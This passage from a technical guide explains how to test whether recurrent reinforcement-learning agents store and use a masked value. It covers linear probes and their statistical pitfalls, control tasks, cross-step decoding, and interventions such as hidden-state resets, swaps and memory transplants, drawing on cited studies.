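- Train an agent that can look back at the whole history. In Li and colleagues' robot tasks such agents reached 88–100% success, so the observations contained what was needed and the expert's behaviour was learnable. If this agent fails too, the fault may be in the task or the data.
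- Enlarge the memory, but interpret the result with care. One robot task required 3 bits, for which eight code states are enough. Success rose from 0 of 24 runs with eight states to 15 with sixteen and 23 with twenty-four, yet the successful codes still held only about 3 bits. The extra states made the memory easier to learn. Their GRUs with 4 or 8 units failed in the T-maze where the 128-unit one succeeded, but the smaller versions also had smaller input and output layers, so that comparison can't isolate memory size.
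- Train for longer. This is cheap to try but often inconclusive. Doubling the training left Li and colleagues' agents at 0 of 8 in two of the harder robot settings.
- Repeat the training with different random starting weights. Even 0 successes in 8 runs is compatible with a true success rate of up to 32%, so one or two failed runs say very little.
- Check whether the value is in the hidden state just after the cue, and again just before the agent needs it. If it was there and has gone, the network failed to retain it. If it was never there, the delay isn't to blame.

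In Li and colleagues' weighing task, the object had one of four weights, and most runs failed. The last check showed that information was typically missing before the wait began, rather than lost during it. The typical code held about 1.5 of the 2 bits when the robot put the object down and still held 1.5 when the wait ended, because two neighbouring weights had shared a code from the beginning. With the shorter wait, adding supervision from the first step of the episode, focused on the grasp and the placement, raised the number of sufficient runs from one of eight to all eight.

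Even then, the robots chose the correct side to grasp only 30% of the time when they acted on their own, against a chance level of 25%. They lifted the object so clumsily that the arm didn't sag the way they had learned to interpret. When the scripted expert weighed the object and the robots then took over, they chose correctly 99% of the time.

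## Reading the hidden state with linear probes

In the weighing task, the hidden state was usually missing some information about the weight before the wait began. An experimenter could not have learned this from the score alone. Finding out when a value disappears requires measuring the hidden state step by step, usually with a linear probe.

### Fitting the probe

1. Freeze the trained agent's weights.
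2. Run the agent through several thousand fresh episodes with the mask on. Record h_t at every step, along with the private value s that opened the episode.
3. Divide the episodes into a training set and a test set, keeping all the steps of an episode together.
4. For each step t, fit a separate classifier that predicts s from h_t.
5. Report accuracy on the test episodes for each step and for each training run of the agent.

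The classifier gives each symbol k a score and converts the scores into probabilities with the softmax function:

p(k | h_t) = exp(w_k · h_t + b_k) / Σ_j exp(w_j · h_t + b_j)

Fitting means choosing the weights w and constants b that minimise the loss

L = −(1/N) Σ_n log p(s_n | h_t,n) + λ Σ_k |w_k|²

where n runs over the N training episodes. The first term is large when the probe gives the correct symbol a low probability. The second is the L2 penalty on large weights. An experimenter who wants to try several values of λ should compare them on a third set of episodes and leave the test set alone.

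The split in step 3 matters most when one probe covers many steps. Hidden states from the same episode resemble each other and share a label, so a probe can score well by recognising episodes it has already seen. *Memory Control Signals Emerge Before Action in Long Horizon Agents* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) probes a language model for signs that an agent needs to compress or recall its history. Its 72,912 decision points come from only 600 questions, so it goes further than step 3 and keeps all the points from a question in the same split.

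In a small task, fresh episodes may repeat hidden states from the probe's training set. If only the symbol varies in the button task, a frozen network can produce only three different hidden states at t = 9, so the test set repeats the training set. The probe can then score 1.000 if the three states differ at all. In Wu and Xiao's game, an agent has 18 combinations of state and context, so h_0 takes 18 values. A linear classifier with 128 inputs can in general fit any labelling of up to 129 points, so being linear doesn't restrict the probe at that step.

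Varying the scenery or the messages makes the test harder. Another option is to fit the probe on episodes with contexts 0 to 3 and test it on contexts 4 and 5. If the probe still works, the hidden state holds the agent's state in a form that doesn't depend on the context.

### What an accuracy is worth

With 10,000 test episodes and three equally likely symbols, a probe at chance has an expected accuracy of 1/3, with a standard error of √(1/3 × 2/3 / 10,000), or about 0.005. This error covers only the random sampling of episodes. Training runs also differ, so a claim about a kind of agent should use the number of runs as its sample size, not the number of episodes. For the partner's state at t = 0, Wu and Xiao report an accuracy of 0.334 with a spread of 0.009 across ten runs. Sampling alone would produce that spread with about 2,700 test episodes, so they may have used the rest of their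 10,000 to fit the probe.

A score can be clearly above chance and still mean very little. For K equally likely values and an error rate e, the probe's predictions carry at least

log₂ K − H(e) − e log₂(K − 1) bits

about the value, where H(e) = −e log₂ e − (1 − e) log₂(1 − e). The predictions carry exactly this much when the errors are spread evenly over the wrong answers. With three symbols the formula gives:

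| Probe accuracy | 0.333 | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bits, at least | 0 | 0.001 | 0.08 | 0.40 | 1.02 | 1.49 | 1.585 |

An accuracy of 35% is more than three standard errors above chance, but it corresponds to a thousandth of a bit of information. At 90% accuracy, about a third of the required 1.585 bits is still missing.

Even at the same accuracy, the pattern of a probe's errors can greatly change how much information its predictions carry. Suppose a probe always recognises the triangle but guesses between the circle and the square. Its accuracy is 2/3, and its predictions carry 0.92 bits. If its errors were spread evenly, its predictions would carry only 0.33 bits at the same accuracy. Experimenters should therefore publish the full table of true against predicted symbols as well as the accuracy.

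When the probe predicts the wrong symbol, the agent may have stored that symbol, or it may have stored nothing clear, so that the prediction is little more than a guess. To tell these apart, the experimenter can fit two more probes on separate halves of the training episodes and compare their predictions on the episodes that the first probe got wrong. If both predict the same wrong symbol, the hidden state probably resembles the one for that symbol, and if they disagree, it probably held little information about the symbol.

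### Checking the base rate

Wu and Xiao also used a probe to look for signs that the channel had garbled a message. One version predicts from h_t whether the channel will garble the token sent at step t. It scored 0.700, which is worse than the 0.75 from always predicting "not garbled", since the channel garbles only a quarter of the tokens.

The probe had no information about garbling at step t, because the network computes h_t before the channel acts. Wu and Xiao explain that a probe with 128 numbers and no signal fits noise, and so misclassifies some cases that a constant guess would get right. If an uninformed probe predicts "garbled" in a fraction r of cases, its expected accuracy is 0.75(1 − r) + 0.25r, or 0.75 − 0.5r. The probe's score of 0.700 corresponds to r = 0.1. Wu and Xiao use this result as a negative control. A probe for garbling one step earlier, which the agent can detect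 from the echo, scores 0.928.

Another of their probes predicts which token the channel delivered. It scored 0.747, compared with the 1/7 expected from random guessing among seven tokens. But the hidden state contains the token the agent sent, and the channel delivers that token unchanged about three quarters of the time, so a probe that always predicted the sent token would score about as well.

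Shuffled labels can also give a misleading baseline. Wu and Xiao tested one garbling probe on a new kind of garbling, where it scored 0.871, and compared this with its score of 0.658 against shuffled labels. Even a perfect probe would be expected to score only 0.75² + 0.25² = 0.625 against shuffled labels, because shuffling makes the labels independent of its predictions. Always guessing the more common label would score 0.75, which is a fairer baseline, and the probe still beats it.

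Base rates cause less trouble when the designer makes the symbols equally likely, but they can change during an episode. If agents that saw a triangle tend to finish early, triangles make up a smaller share of the episodes still running at t = 9. The experimenter should therefore compute the chance level separately for each step. Balanced accuracy, the average of the per-class accuracies, avoids the problem because an uninformed probe scores 1/K whatever the base rates are.

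### Untrained networks also remember

The method's main weakness is that a probe may also read the trace of the first input that an untrained network keeps. In an untrained GRU, this trace roughly halves at every step and is down to 0.002 after nine. Computers usually store these numbers with about seven significant digits, so the trace is still tens of thousands of times larger than the rounding error and would need about 15 more steps to shrink to that size. If nothing else disturbs the hidden state, a probe can multiply the trace by a large weight and read the symbol.

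Reservoir computing, a branch of machine learning, relies on this kind of memory. *Reservoir memory machines* (2020) describes the field's standard model, the echo state network, which computes h_t = tanh(U x_t + W h_{t-1}) with fixed random weights U and W. Training changes only a linear output layer, so the system amounts to a linear probe on an untrained recurrent network. The random weights must make the influence of past inputs fade over time, and the number of units limits how much the network can remember.

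Researchers measure this memory by feeding the network a stream of random numbers z and asking how well a linear readout can recover the one from τ steps earlier:

MC_τ = 1 − min_w E[(z_{t−τ} − w · h_t)²] / Var(z_t)

MC_τ is 1 for perfect recovery and 0 for none. Its sum over all delays, including zero, is the total memory capacity. Ballarin, Grigoryeva and Ortega (2023), in *Memory of recurrent networks*, discuss a proof that a random linear network with N units almost surely has a total capacity of N, the maximum possible. They attribute the lower totals found in many simulations to numerical errors in the computation. Such a network with 128 units would have a total capacity of 128, while the button task requires recalling a single input over nine steps.

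Networks with tanh units can remember as much as linear ones or much less, depending on the size of the inputs. Ballarin, Grigoryeva and Ortega (2025), in *Memory capacity of nonlinear recurrent networks*, prove that the total capacity of such a random network can be anywhere from 1 to N. If each input is large enough to push every unit to its limit, whatever the unit's previous state, the hidden state depends only on the latest input and the capacity is 1. If the inputs are small enough, the units respond in proportion to them and the network behaves like a linear one. In the simulations of *Exploring Transfer Function Nonlinearity in Echo State Networks* (2015), tanh networks matched the capacity of linear ones when a scaling parameter was below 0.05.

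These results concern plain random networks, so the exact capacities don't carry over to GRUs. They do show that an untrained control has to receive the same inputs as the trained agent, at the same scale. The simplest way to do this is to record the trained agent's inputs and play them back to the untrained network. In the communication game, this works only for agents without the echo. A trained agent's echo contains tokens that encode its state, so playing it back would repeatedly give the untrained network the answer.

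The L2 penalty can also spoil this control. To turn a difference of 0.002 in one unit into a confident prediction, the probe needs a weight in the thousands, and with λ = 0.01 the penalty on such a weight far exceeds any reduction in prediction loss. The probe will probably just predict the most common symbol, and the experimenter will wrongly conclude that the untrained network lost the information. Rescaling every unit to the same variance before fitting reduces the problem, as does trying much smaller values of λ. The same rescaling and values of λ should be used for both networks.

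### Control tasks

*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) addresses a related problem in language models. A probe with enough capacity and data can learn almost any labelling, so high accuracy may reflect what the probe learned more than how the network represents the input. Hewitt and Liang trained probes to predict each word's part of speech, such as noun or verb, from the hidden states of ELMo, a language model built from LSTMs. For comparison, they gave every word a random part of speech, the same wherever the word appeared, and fitted the probes again to these labels. A probe can learn the random labels only by memorising each word's label. They define selectivity as the accuracy on the real labels minus the accuracy on the random ones.

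| Hidden states | Probe | Real labels (%) | Random labels (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained LSTM | Linear | 96.3 | 75.7 | 20.6 |
| ELMo, first layer | Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| ELMo, second layer | Linear | 96.6 | 65.2 | 31.4 |
| ELMo, first layer | One hidden layer | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |

A probe on the second layer of ELMo is barely more accurate than one on a network with random weights. Selectivity distinguishes the two networks, because the untrained network's hidden states make it easier for a probe to identify the word itself. This example isn't quite a case of memory, since the word is in the current input, as the private value is at t = 0. But it shows how misleading a comparison with chance can be when the input supplies most of the answer. Hewitt and Liang add that Zhang and Bowman had earlier distinguished trained from untrained networks by giving the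 probe fewer training examples, which is also easy to try in a memory test.

They also tried to make probes more selective. Restricting a probe's hidden layer to 10 units raised its selectivity from 4.5 to 16.6 and lowered its accuracy by 0.1 points. Dropout, which switches off random units during training and was then the most popular way to restrain probes, did not reliably improve selectivity.

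Several later papers criticised the method. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the random control task is too unlike language. "Love" is sometimes a noun and sometimes a verb, but in the control task it always has the same label, so the best solution is memorisation. The paper suggests altering the representation instead of the labels. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) replaces accuracy with the number of bits needed to transmit the labels to someone who already has the hidden states. This measure reflects the effort of extracting the information as well as the final accuracy, and it doesn't require the careful probe tuning that selectivity does.

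The criticism in *Probing via Prompting* (2022) matters most for a memory test. The paper's probing method scored 74.48% on the random labels, only 19.80 points below its score on the real ones. It would therefore rank worst in the comparison by selectivity, although it ranked best on the paper's other tests. The paper's explanation is that the representation may still contain the information needed to predict random labels. If the hidden state identifies the word, it also determines the word's random label.

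The same problem arises with a masked value. Giving the three symbols random labels only renames them. Giving random labels to the 18 combinations of state and context is no better, because a linear probe may learn all 18 labels, and selectivity would then be zero even if the network stored the state perfectly.

Researchers still use control tasks, and the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) presents selectivity as the standard correction to probe accuracy. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) adapts control tasks to probes that predict which hidden states from a language model's reasoning will lead to success when patched into another run. States from early positions succeed more often, so a probe could score well by working out the position. One control therefore shuffles the real labels only among states at the same position.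 All 50 main probes beat this control, by an average of 0.284 on one model and 0.263 on another, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1. A probe that covers several steps of a masking task needs the same control, with labels shuffled only among states at the same time step.

### Controls for a masked value

Five controls cover most of what can go wrong.

| Control | Procedure | Result if the agent has learned to store the value |
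|---|---|---|
| Untrained network | Probe the same network with random weights and the same inputs | Clearly lower accuracy at late steps |
| Shuffled labels | Shuffle the symbols between episodes and fit the probe again | 1/3 |
| Masked input | Fit the probe to x_t instead of h_t, for t ≥ 1 | 1/3 |
| Added noise | Add random numbers to the hidden states, in growing amounts | Accuracy survives more noise than in the untrained network |
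| Irrelevant cue | Show a second random symbol at t = 0, mask it, and never reward it | Lower accuracy for this cue than for the rewarded one |

The untrained control should use several sets of random weights, because some will preserve more information than others by chance. If the untrained network also scores 1.000, the experimenter has to use noise or the second cue.

Shuffling the labels detects mistakes in the analysis, such as including the label in the probe's input or scoring the probe on its own training data. It can't detect an untrained trace, because shuffling destroys the link between a real trace and its symbol.

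Fitting a probe to the masked input tests for a leak. A leak can be spread over several steps, so fitting a probe to the whole sequence x_1 to x_t is also worthwhile. In a similar check, Wang and colleagues measured how well observable facts, such as the length of the history, the number of turns and the type of tool, predicted an agent's need to compress its history. Predictions from these facts scored 0.758 and predictions from the hidden state scored 0.831, where guessing scores 0.5. The hidden state therefore added 0.073 to what the observable facts gave. Comparing it only with guessing would have put the gain at 0.331, more than four times as much.

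Adding noise to the hidden states helps distinguish a faint trace from a strong one. If the hidden states for two symbols differ by 0.002 in one unit, noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 lowers the best possible probe's accuracy from 100% to 54%. With a difference of 1, which is about what a latch provides, accuracy stays near 100%. But if all 128 units carry the faint trace, a probe can average out much of the noise and still reach 87%. The experimenter should therefore plot accuracy against the amount of noise for both networks rather than pick a single level. Adding the noise at every step while the network runs is a harsher test, because a latch corrects small disturbances and a fading trace doesn't.

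The irrelevant cue is the most informative of the five because it allows a comparison within one network. Both cues arrive at the same step in the same format, and an untrained network should on average retain them equally well. If a trained agent retains the rewarded cue better, the reward must be responsible. To rule out a chance difference between the input units, the designer can swap the roles of the two cues in half the training runs. Equal probe accuracy on the two cues is harder to interpret, because an agent loses nothing by keeping a useless value, and the agents that Lambrechts and colleagues trained discarded irrelevant information only slowly.

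### A code that stays the same, or changes

Fitting a new probe at every step shows that the value is present each time, but not whether it stays in the same form. To test this, the experimenter applies the probe fitted at one step to the hidden states at other steps, a method neuroscientists call cross-temporal decoding. *Reconciling persistent and dynamic hypotheses of working memory coding in prefrontal cortex* describes the procedure for brain recordings, with a decoder trained at each of n time points and tested at all of them to give an n × n table. According to *Dynamic layer-specific processing in the prefrontal cortex during working memory*, the diagonal shows how much information is present at each moment, and high values off the diagonal mean that the code is stable.

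If an experimenter fits a probe at t = 3 to a network that holds the symbol perfectly throughout, the probe's accuracy at later steps depends on how the network stores the symbol.

| How the network stores the symbol | t = 3 | t = 4 | t = 5 | t = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A latch in fixed units | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Three patterns that swap roles in a cycle at each step | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
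| New units at every step | 1.00 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |

A new probe fitted at each step would score 1.00 in every cell. The scores of 0 in the second row are as informative as the scores of 1, because a probe that is always wrong must be reading a signal whose meaning has changed.

Experiments on working memory have found both stable and changing codes. The review *Beyond the brain-computer interface* describes recordings from monkeys attending to a location. The code in the frontal eye field, a brain region, carried over from any moment to any other, while the code in a parietal region did not. Spaak, Watanabe and colleagues (2017), in *Stable and Dynamic Coding for Working Memory in Primate Prefrontal Cortex*, recorded from four monkeys doing versions of the delayed eye-movement task from 1989. The code changed while the animals perceived the cue, encoded it and responded, but its geometry,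 meaning how similar the patterns for different locations were, stayed the same throughout. A rotation has this effect because it moves every pattern, so an old probe can fail, but preserves the distances between the patterns.

If a memory's neural code changes over time, a downstream brain area would have to keep track of what each neuron currently meant, as the review *Persistent Activity During Working Memory From Front to Back* points out. One answer is that part of the activity stays stable while the rest changes. Parthasarathy, Tang and colleagues (2019), in *Time-invariant working memory representations in the presence of code-morphing*, studied monkeys whose prefrontal code changed when a distracting stimulus appeared. They found a small set of dimensions within the activity that held the memory in the same form before and after the distractor. In human volunteers, Wolff, Jochim and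 colleagues (2020), in *Drifting codes within a stable coding scheme for working memory*, found that brain activity drifted during the delay while the scheme for coding remembered orientations stayed the same.

An experimenter can look for such a stable part in an agent by fitting one probe to all the steps together. *Reservoir Computing Properties of Neural Dynamics in Prefrontal Cortex* did something similar with a random recurrent network and with recordings from monkeys, training a single linear readout to give a steady output from changing activity. If one probe works at every step, the network holds the value in at least one form that doesn't change, even if probes fitted at single steps don't transfer to other steps.

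Cross-step testing can also help distinguish a latch from an untrained trace. In a random linear network, an input that arrived τ steps ago appears in the hidden state multiplied τ times by the recurrent weights, so its direction generally changes at each step. But a GRU copies part of its old state directly, which keeps some of the trace in the same direction. Transfer between steps therefore supports a latch without proving it.

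A probe may fail to transfer between time steps even if the agent still remembers, because the hidden state can encode the same information differently over time. In *Optimal information loading into working memory explains dynamic coding*, networks optimised for a memory task develop changing codes as a by-product of loading information in the way that best preserves it. Wu and Xiao's task gives another reason to expect the hidden state to change. The correct action for a given state and context changes at every step in a three-step cycle, but the output layers are fixed, so part of the hidden state has to change with the action. A probe that relied on that part might work at t = 3, 6 and 9 and fail in between.

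### Moving a probe to another agent

Wu and Xiao fitted own-state probes to agents trained with or without the echo, then tested them on agents from the other condition. The probes scored 1.00 on the agents they were fitted to, but their average accuracy on the others was 0.38, close to chance, with a spread of 0.12. Fresh probes score 1.000 on both kinds of agent, so all the agents hold the information, but they store it in different places. Nothing in the reward determines which of the 128 units hold the state, and reordering the units along with their weights leaves the network's behaviour exactly the same.

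If the transferred probes were guessing independently in each episode, sampling error would spread their scores by only about 0.01. The observed spread of 0.12 means that some scored well above chance and others well below it. A probe can easily score this far from chance on an unfamiliar network by consistently reading one symbol as another.

Wu and Xiao tested whether a probe for garbled messages would transfer between the two conditions, using the own-state probe as a control. The garbling probe's accuracy fell from 0.94 to 0.57, and the own-state probe failed at least as badly. They concluded that the hidden states differ in general, and that the test provides no specific evidence about the echo, such as whether agents with it represent garbling in a special way. They don't report moving a probe between two runs from the same condition, so the result doesn't show how much of the difference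 came from the echo and how much from training a second network.

In a masking test, the experimenter therefore fits a new probe to each agent and compares the probes' accuracies rather than their weights. To use one agent's probe on another, the experimenter can first run both agents through the same episodes and fit a linear map from one agent's hidden states to the other's.

### Values that a linear probe misses

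A linear probe can score at chance even when the hidden state determines the value exactly. Suppose an agent in the communication game stores the sum (s + c) mod 3 in one group of units and its context c in another. Together these determine the state s. But each sum is equally common for all three states, and so is each context, so neither group alone carries information about s. A linear probe can only add up separate contributions from the two groups, so the weights that minimise its loss are all zero, and it scores 1/3.

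This worry is realistic because an agent needs only the sum to choose its actions. The remedy is to also fit probes for other quantities that would be enough for the task. A linear probe for (s + c) mod 3 would read this agent's memory perfectly.

If no candidate comes to mind, the experimenter can try a probe with a hidden layer, which can detect combinations. Hewitt and Liang did this for a harder task, finding the word that each word in a sentence depends on. Their linear-style probe scored 89.0%, and one with a hidden layer scored 92.3%. The larger probe also scored 93.0% on random labels, compared with 82.4% for the simpler one, so some of its advantage may have come from memorising. After tuning for selectivity, the larger probes could still be slightly more accurate, and Hewitt and Liang conclude that the simpler kind could not detect some of the information about sentence structure.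 Wang and colleagues found no such gap, with scores of 0.827 for their probe with a hidden layer and 0.831 for the linear one. A more powerful probe is also better at detecting a faint or tangled trace, so the untrained control matters more.

The weights of a successful probe mark one place where the network holds a value, but the network may hold copies in many others. Wu and Xiao fitted a linear probe for the token the channel had delivered, removed every direction the probe used from the hidden states, and fitted a new one. Balanced accuracy at t = 2 fell from 0.623 to 0.432, still three times the chance level of 0.143. They repeated the removal until only about 8 to 10 of the 128 dimensions were left, and new probes could still recover some information about the token.

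## Testing whether the stored value is used

A hidden state can hold a value in several places at once, and the agent's behaviour may depend on all, some or none of them. In Wu and Xiao's agents, the output layers turn the 128 numbers of the hidden state into 13 scores, seven for the tokens and three for each action. Each score is a weighted sum, so together they can depend on at most 13 of the 128 dimensions, and at least 115 have no direct effect on what the agent does. Information in those 115 can affect behaviour only if a later update carries it into the other 13, and no update follows the last step, t = 9. A probe at that step could therefore score 1.000 by reading information that has no effect on the agent's behaviour.

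*Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory* (2026) reports an extreme case, in which probes identified a cue from an untrained recurrent network's hidden state with scores of 0.94 to 1.00, although the network had never learned to act on it. Probe results and behavior can also diverge in trained agents. In *Predictive Allostatic Organization in Recurrent and Spiking Agents Under Partial Observability*, Hayes (2026) disabled parts of trained agents in a foraging task, then measured the agents' success and how well a probe could predict that success from their early internal activity. Both measures got worse in only 13 of 55 combinations of agent and damage.

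### A stored state and a wrong action

When Wu and Xiao tested their agents on contexts 6, 7 and 8, which they had left out of training, a probe still read the partner's state from the hidden state with an accuracy of 1.000 by t = 2. But the agents chose the correct partner-state action only 32.9% of the time, compared with 91.1% on familiar contexts. They scored 33.3% without messages, so having the partner's state in the hidden state did not improve their accuracy. Their accuracy on own-state actions also fell to chance.

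The scores aren't enough to conclude that the actions had stopped depending on the stored states. The new contexts leave remainders of 0, 1 and 2 when divided by 3, so an agent that treated every unfamiliar context as context 0 would be right exactly a third of the time, even if its actions followed the partner's state perfectly. To test whether the actions still depended on the stored states, an experimenter would have to compare the two separately for each context and time step.

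The agents also kept using their own stored state to choose messages, even though their own-state actions were at chance. On the new contexts, their messages carried 0.144 bits about the sender's state and 0.004 bits about the partner's, much as before. A claim that an agent "uses" a stored value should therefore specify which behaviour it is used for.

### Four interventions

The direct way to test whether the agent uses the stored value is to change the hidden state and watch what the agent does. Here are four ways to do this, with predictions for the button task.

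| Intervention | New hidden state | Predicted button press | Conclusion if the prediction holds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reset | Zeros, or the network's starting state | Right a third of the time | The choice depends on something in the hidden state |
| Swap | The hidden state from a donor episode | The donor's button | The choice depends on the value stored there |
| Removal | h − P(h − h̄) | Right a third of the time | The choice needs the directions that the probe found |
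| Shift | h + α(w_k − w_j) | The button for symbol k | Moving along those directions is enough to control the choice |

In the third row, h̄ is the average hidden state at that step, and P keeps only the part of a vector that lies along the probe's directions. In the fourth row, w_j and w_k are the probe's weights for the old and new symbols, and α sets the size of the shift. Tests further down the table support more specific conclusions when they succeed, but their failures are harder to interpret, because removal and shifting both assume the probe found the directions the agent relies on.

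### Resetting the hidden state

Resetting an agent's hidden state after step 4 of the communication game, with its partner silent, should reduce the agent's own-state accuracy from 97.5% to one third, the level expected without memory. But losing the stored value may not be the only cause of the drop. The reset also erases everything else in the hidden state, including the partner's state and the last token received. The agent has also never had an empty memory halfway through an episode, which alone could make it perform badly.

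*MemJev* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports results that help separate the benefit of memory from the harm of removing it from a system trained to use it. The system chooses subgoals for a robot arm, using a fixed-size recurrent state that holds its visual history and direct access to the last eight frames. It succeeded 57.3% of the time across 16 tasks. When the researchers cleared the state before every decision and rebuilt it from those eight frames, success fell to 26.8%. A version trained without recurrent memory reached 38.2% from the same eight frames. So about 19 points of the 30.5-point drop are the benefit of having memory over being trained without it. The other 11 or so probably arise because the original system never learned to work without its memory.

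Wang, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Remember Less, Adapt Longer*, found the same problem in agents that carry a short summary of their experience and rewrite it every 32 steps. (This is a different team from the one that probed language models for memory-control signals.) With the summary cleared, the agents scored no better on a T-maze than if they always turned the same way, as expected if they used the summary. On a card-counting task, however, they scored well below agents trained with no summary.

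Replacing the hidden state with an average over many episodes can also give misleading results, though it seems less disruptive than setting it to zero. If the network latches each of three symbols as a stable pattern, the average of those patterns may be a state the network never produces. The network may then settle into one of the three patterns, and the agent will press a button as consistently as if it had remembered the symbol.

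A reset can also have no effect on an agent that does remember, if the value is available outside the recurrent state. Hayes's agents receive a fading record of recent cues as part of their input, so resetting the recurrent state alone would leave that record intact. Removing the record lowered the share of episodes completed safely and efficiently by 0.313 on average, while removing the record and resetting the state lowered it by only 0.240. The size of a drop is evidently a poor measure of how much useful information was removed.

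One remedy is to restore part of the memory after clearing it. In *Memory That Changes Action Is Not Memory That Guides It* (2026), researchers cleared a robot's memory bank in 36 episodes, then either left it empty or restored one small protected component. Restoring the component raised the success rate by 38.9 percentage points, with 15 episodes improving and one getting worse. Both conditions include the same clearing, so the disruption it causes can't explain the difference.

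### Swapping the hidden state

A swap, or memory transplant, is less likely to create an unfamiliar state, because the network itself produced the donor's hidden state. Suppose the recipient in the communication game has state 0 and context 4, and the donor has state 2 and context 3. The experimenter copies the donor's hidden state after step 4 into the recipient, then lets the recipient continue with its own input at t = 5. That input includes context 4 and the clock, but not the recipient's state. The recipient's next own-state action depends on what the hidden state holds:

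| What determines the action | Calculation | Action at t = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| The recipient's state, held in some other carrier | (0 + 4 + 5) mod 3 | 0 |
| The donor's state, held in the hidden state | (2 + 4 + 5) mod 3 | 2 |
| The donor's state and context, stored as a sum | (2 + 3 + 5) mod 3 | 1 |

The last row is for an agent that stores only the sum of its state and context. Because the donor has a different context, the swap shows whether the agent stores that sum or the state alone.

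The experimenter has to replace h_4 rather than h_5. Replacing h_5 would make the output layers read the action directly from the donor's finished hidden state. The recipient would then repeat the action the donor chose for its own context, here action 1, and the experimenter might mistake this for evidence of a stored sum. Similarly, the swap in the button task has to come before the network processes the input at t = 9.

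A full test covers all nine combinations of donor and recipient states. In the three where the states are the same, the swap should leave the correct action unchanged if the contexts also match, and any loss of accuracy then measures the damage done by the swap itself. For the other six, the experimenter should report how often the action fits the donor's state, the recipient's state and neither.

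If donors are chosen at random, accuracy alone can't distinguish an agent that follows the donor perfectly from one that the swap has merely confused. Both will be right about their own state a third of the time, the first because a third of the donors share that state.

Park and colleagues ran a swap but reported only success rates. Replacing the robot's recurrent state with one from another episode of the same task, taken at the corresponding point, lowered success from 57.3% to 36.6%. The contents clearly matter, but the robot may or may not have been doing what would have been right in the donor's episode. The results for separate groups of tasks give a hint about what the donor supplies:

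| Task group | Intact memory (%) | Rebuilt from eight frames (%) | Swapped (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting repeated actions | 67.0 | 16.0 | 42.0 |
| Identifying objects or places shown earlier | 65.3 | 26.0 | 28.0 |

A donor at the same point in a counting task has probably completed a similar number of repetitions, so its memory is still somewhat useful. It's much less likely to have seen the same object. General information of this kind may also explain why, in *Coding Agent Memory Post-training* (2026), replacing an agent's saved notes with notes from another task reduced success by 11.5 points, while blanking them reduced it by 14.1.

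Wang and colleagues checked whether the recipient's behaviour followed the donor's memory. In one task, an agent repeatedly searches a dark room for a hidden key and then a door. After a memory transplant from an agent in a different room, the recipient tended to go first to where the donor's key had been. On the card-counting task, the recipient's answers followed the donor's counts until it next rewrote its summary. If the transplant had only confused the recipient, its errors wouldn't have matched a particular donor.

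A swap that merely changes behaviour is much weaker evidence that the agent uses the stored value. *Memory That Changes Action Is Not Memory That Guides It* describes a pair of robot trajectories in which replacing the memory changed how the robot moved but not which way it went. *Investigating Memory in Model-Free RL with POPGym Arcade* (2025) reports that recurrent agents can assign value to irrelevant parts of their history, which then interfere with their actions. Such an agent would react to a swap even if nothing useful had changed.

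When the agent's body also carries the information, the experimenter can swap the hidden state and the pose separately. If a robot leans towards one slot while its transplanted hidden state stores the other, the experimenter can tell from its choice whether it follows its pose or its hidden state.

Wu and Xiao don't report a hidden-state swap. The swap would need no new training, since an experimenter can run the saved agents and copy 128 numbers from one episode to another.

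### Memory transplants in blind navigation

Wijmans, Savva and colleagues (2023), in *Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents*, made a more ambitious transplant, from one agent to another. Their agents move through virtual copies of real houses without vision, hearing or touch. An agent receives the goal's coordinates and its own position and heading relative to where it started. It can move 25 centimetres forward, turn 10 degrees either way, or stop. It succeeds if it stops within 20 centimetres of the goal, and an episode lasts at most 2,000 steps. The agent can detect a wall only when it tries to move and its position changes less than expected.

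In houses that were new to them, the agents reached the goal 95.1% of the time, mostly by following walls, which isn't very efficient. Their path efficiency averaged 62.9%. Each episode's score was the length of the shortest path divided by the length of the agent's path, or zero if the agent failed.

Wijmans and colleagues tested how much of the past the agents used by rebuilding the hidden state at every step from only the last k inputs, starting each time from zeros. With k = 1, the success rate was close to 0%, even though the goal's position was always in the input. Performance kept improving until k reached about 1,000 steps, over which an agent travels 89 metres on average.

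This method repeats the reset at every step, which the researchers acknowledge puts the agents in situations they hadn't trained for. So the researchers also trained agents that could never use more than k inputs. These did better than the original agents restricted to the same k, which suggests that unfamiliarity caused part of the original drop. But even with k = 256, the largest value the researchers could train, agents did worse than those with unlimited memory. This is strong evidence that agents benefit from information more than 256 steps old, but the figure of 1,000 is less certain.

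For the transplant, a first agent walked from a start S to a goal T in an unfamiliar house. A second agent with the same design then started at S with the first agent's final hidden state and walked to T with a path efficiency of 85.0%. In one control, the second agent started with an empty memory. In the other, it received the hidden state of a network with random weights that had been moved along the first agent's path. Efficiency was 13 points higher and success 4 points higher with the trained memory than in either control, and the random network's memory was no better than an empty one.

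Those 13 points are the fairest estimate of what the memory contributed. The gain over the first agent is larger, at 22 points, but second agents with empty memories already averaged about 72%, compared with the first agent's 62.9%. Part of that difference comes from leaving out the 5% of episodes in which the first agent never reached the goal. These count as zero in the first agent's average, and dropping them would by itself raise it to about 66%.

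The second agents took shortcuts, some through places where the first agents had never been. In episodes where the first agent had been inefficient, the second agent's path lay on average 0.32 metres from the nearest point on the first agent's path. The transplanted memory helped just as much when the second agent had to walk back from T to S, so the memory can't have been just a list of moves to replay.

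The second agents also left out the first agents' detours, which were roughly closed loops that took 101 steps on average. Of 216 episodes that the researchers labelled by hand, 62% contained at least one detour. On a measure of how much of the first agent's wandering the second agent avoided, agents given trained memories scored 0.52, against 0.21 for those given empty memories and 0.23 for those given memories from random networks. When Wijmans and colleagues trained a decoder to work out an agent's past positions from its hidden state, it made larger errors for positions on a detour. The first agents therefore seem to have largely forgotten their detours by the end, which may explain part of the second agents' efficiency.

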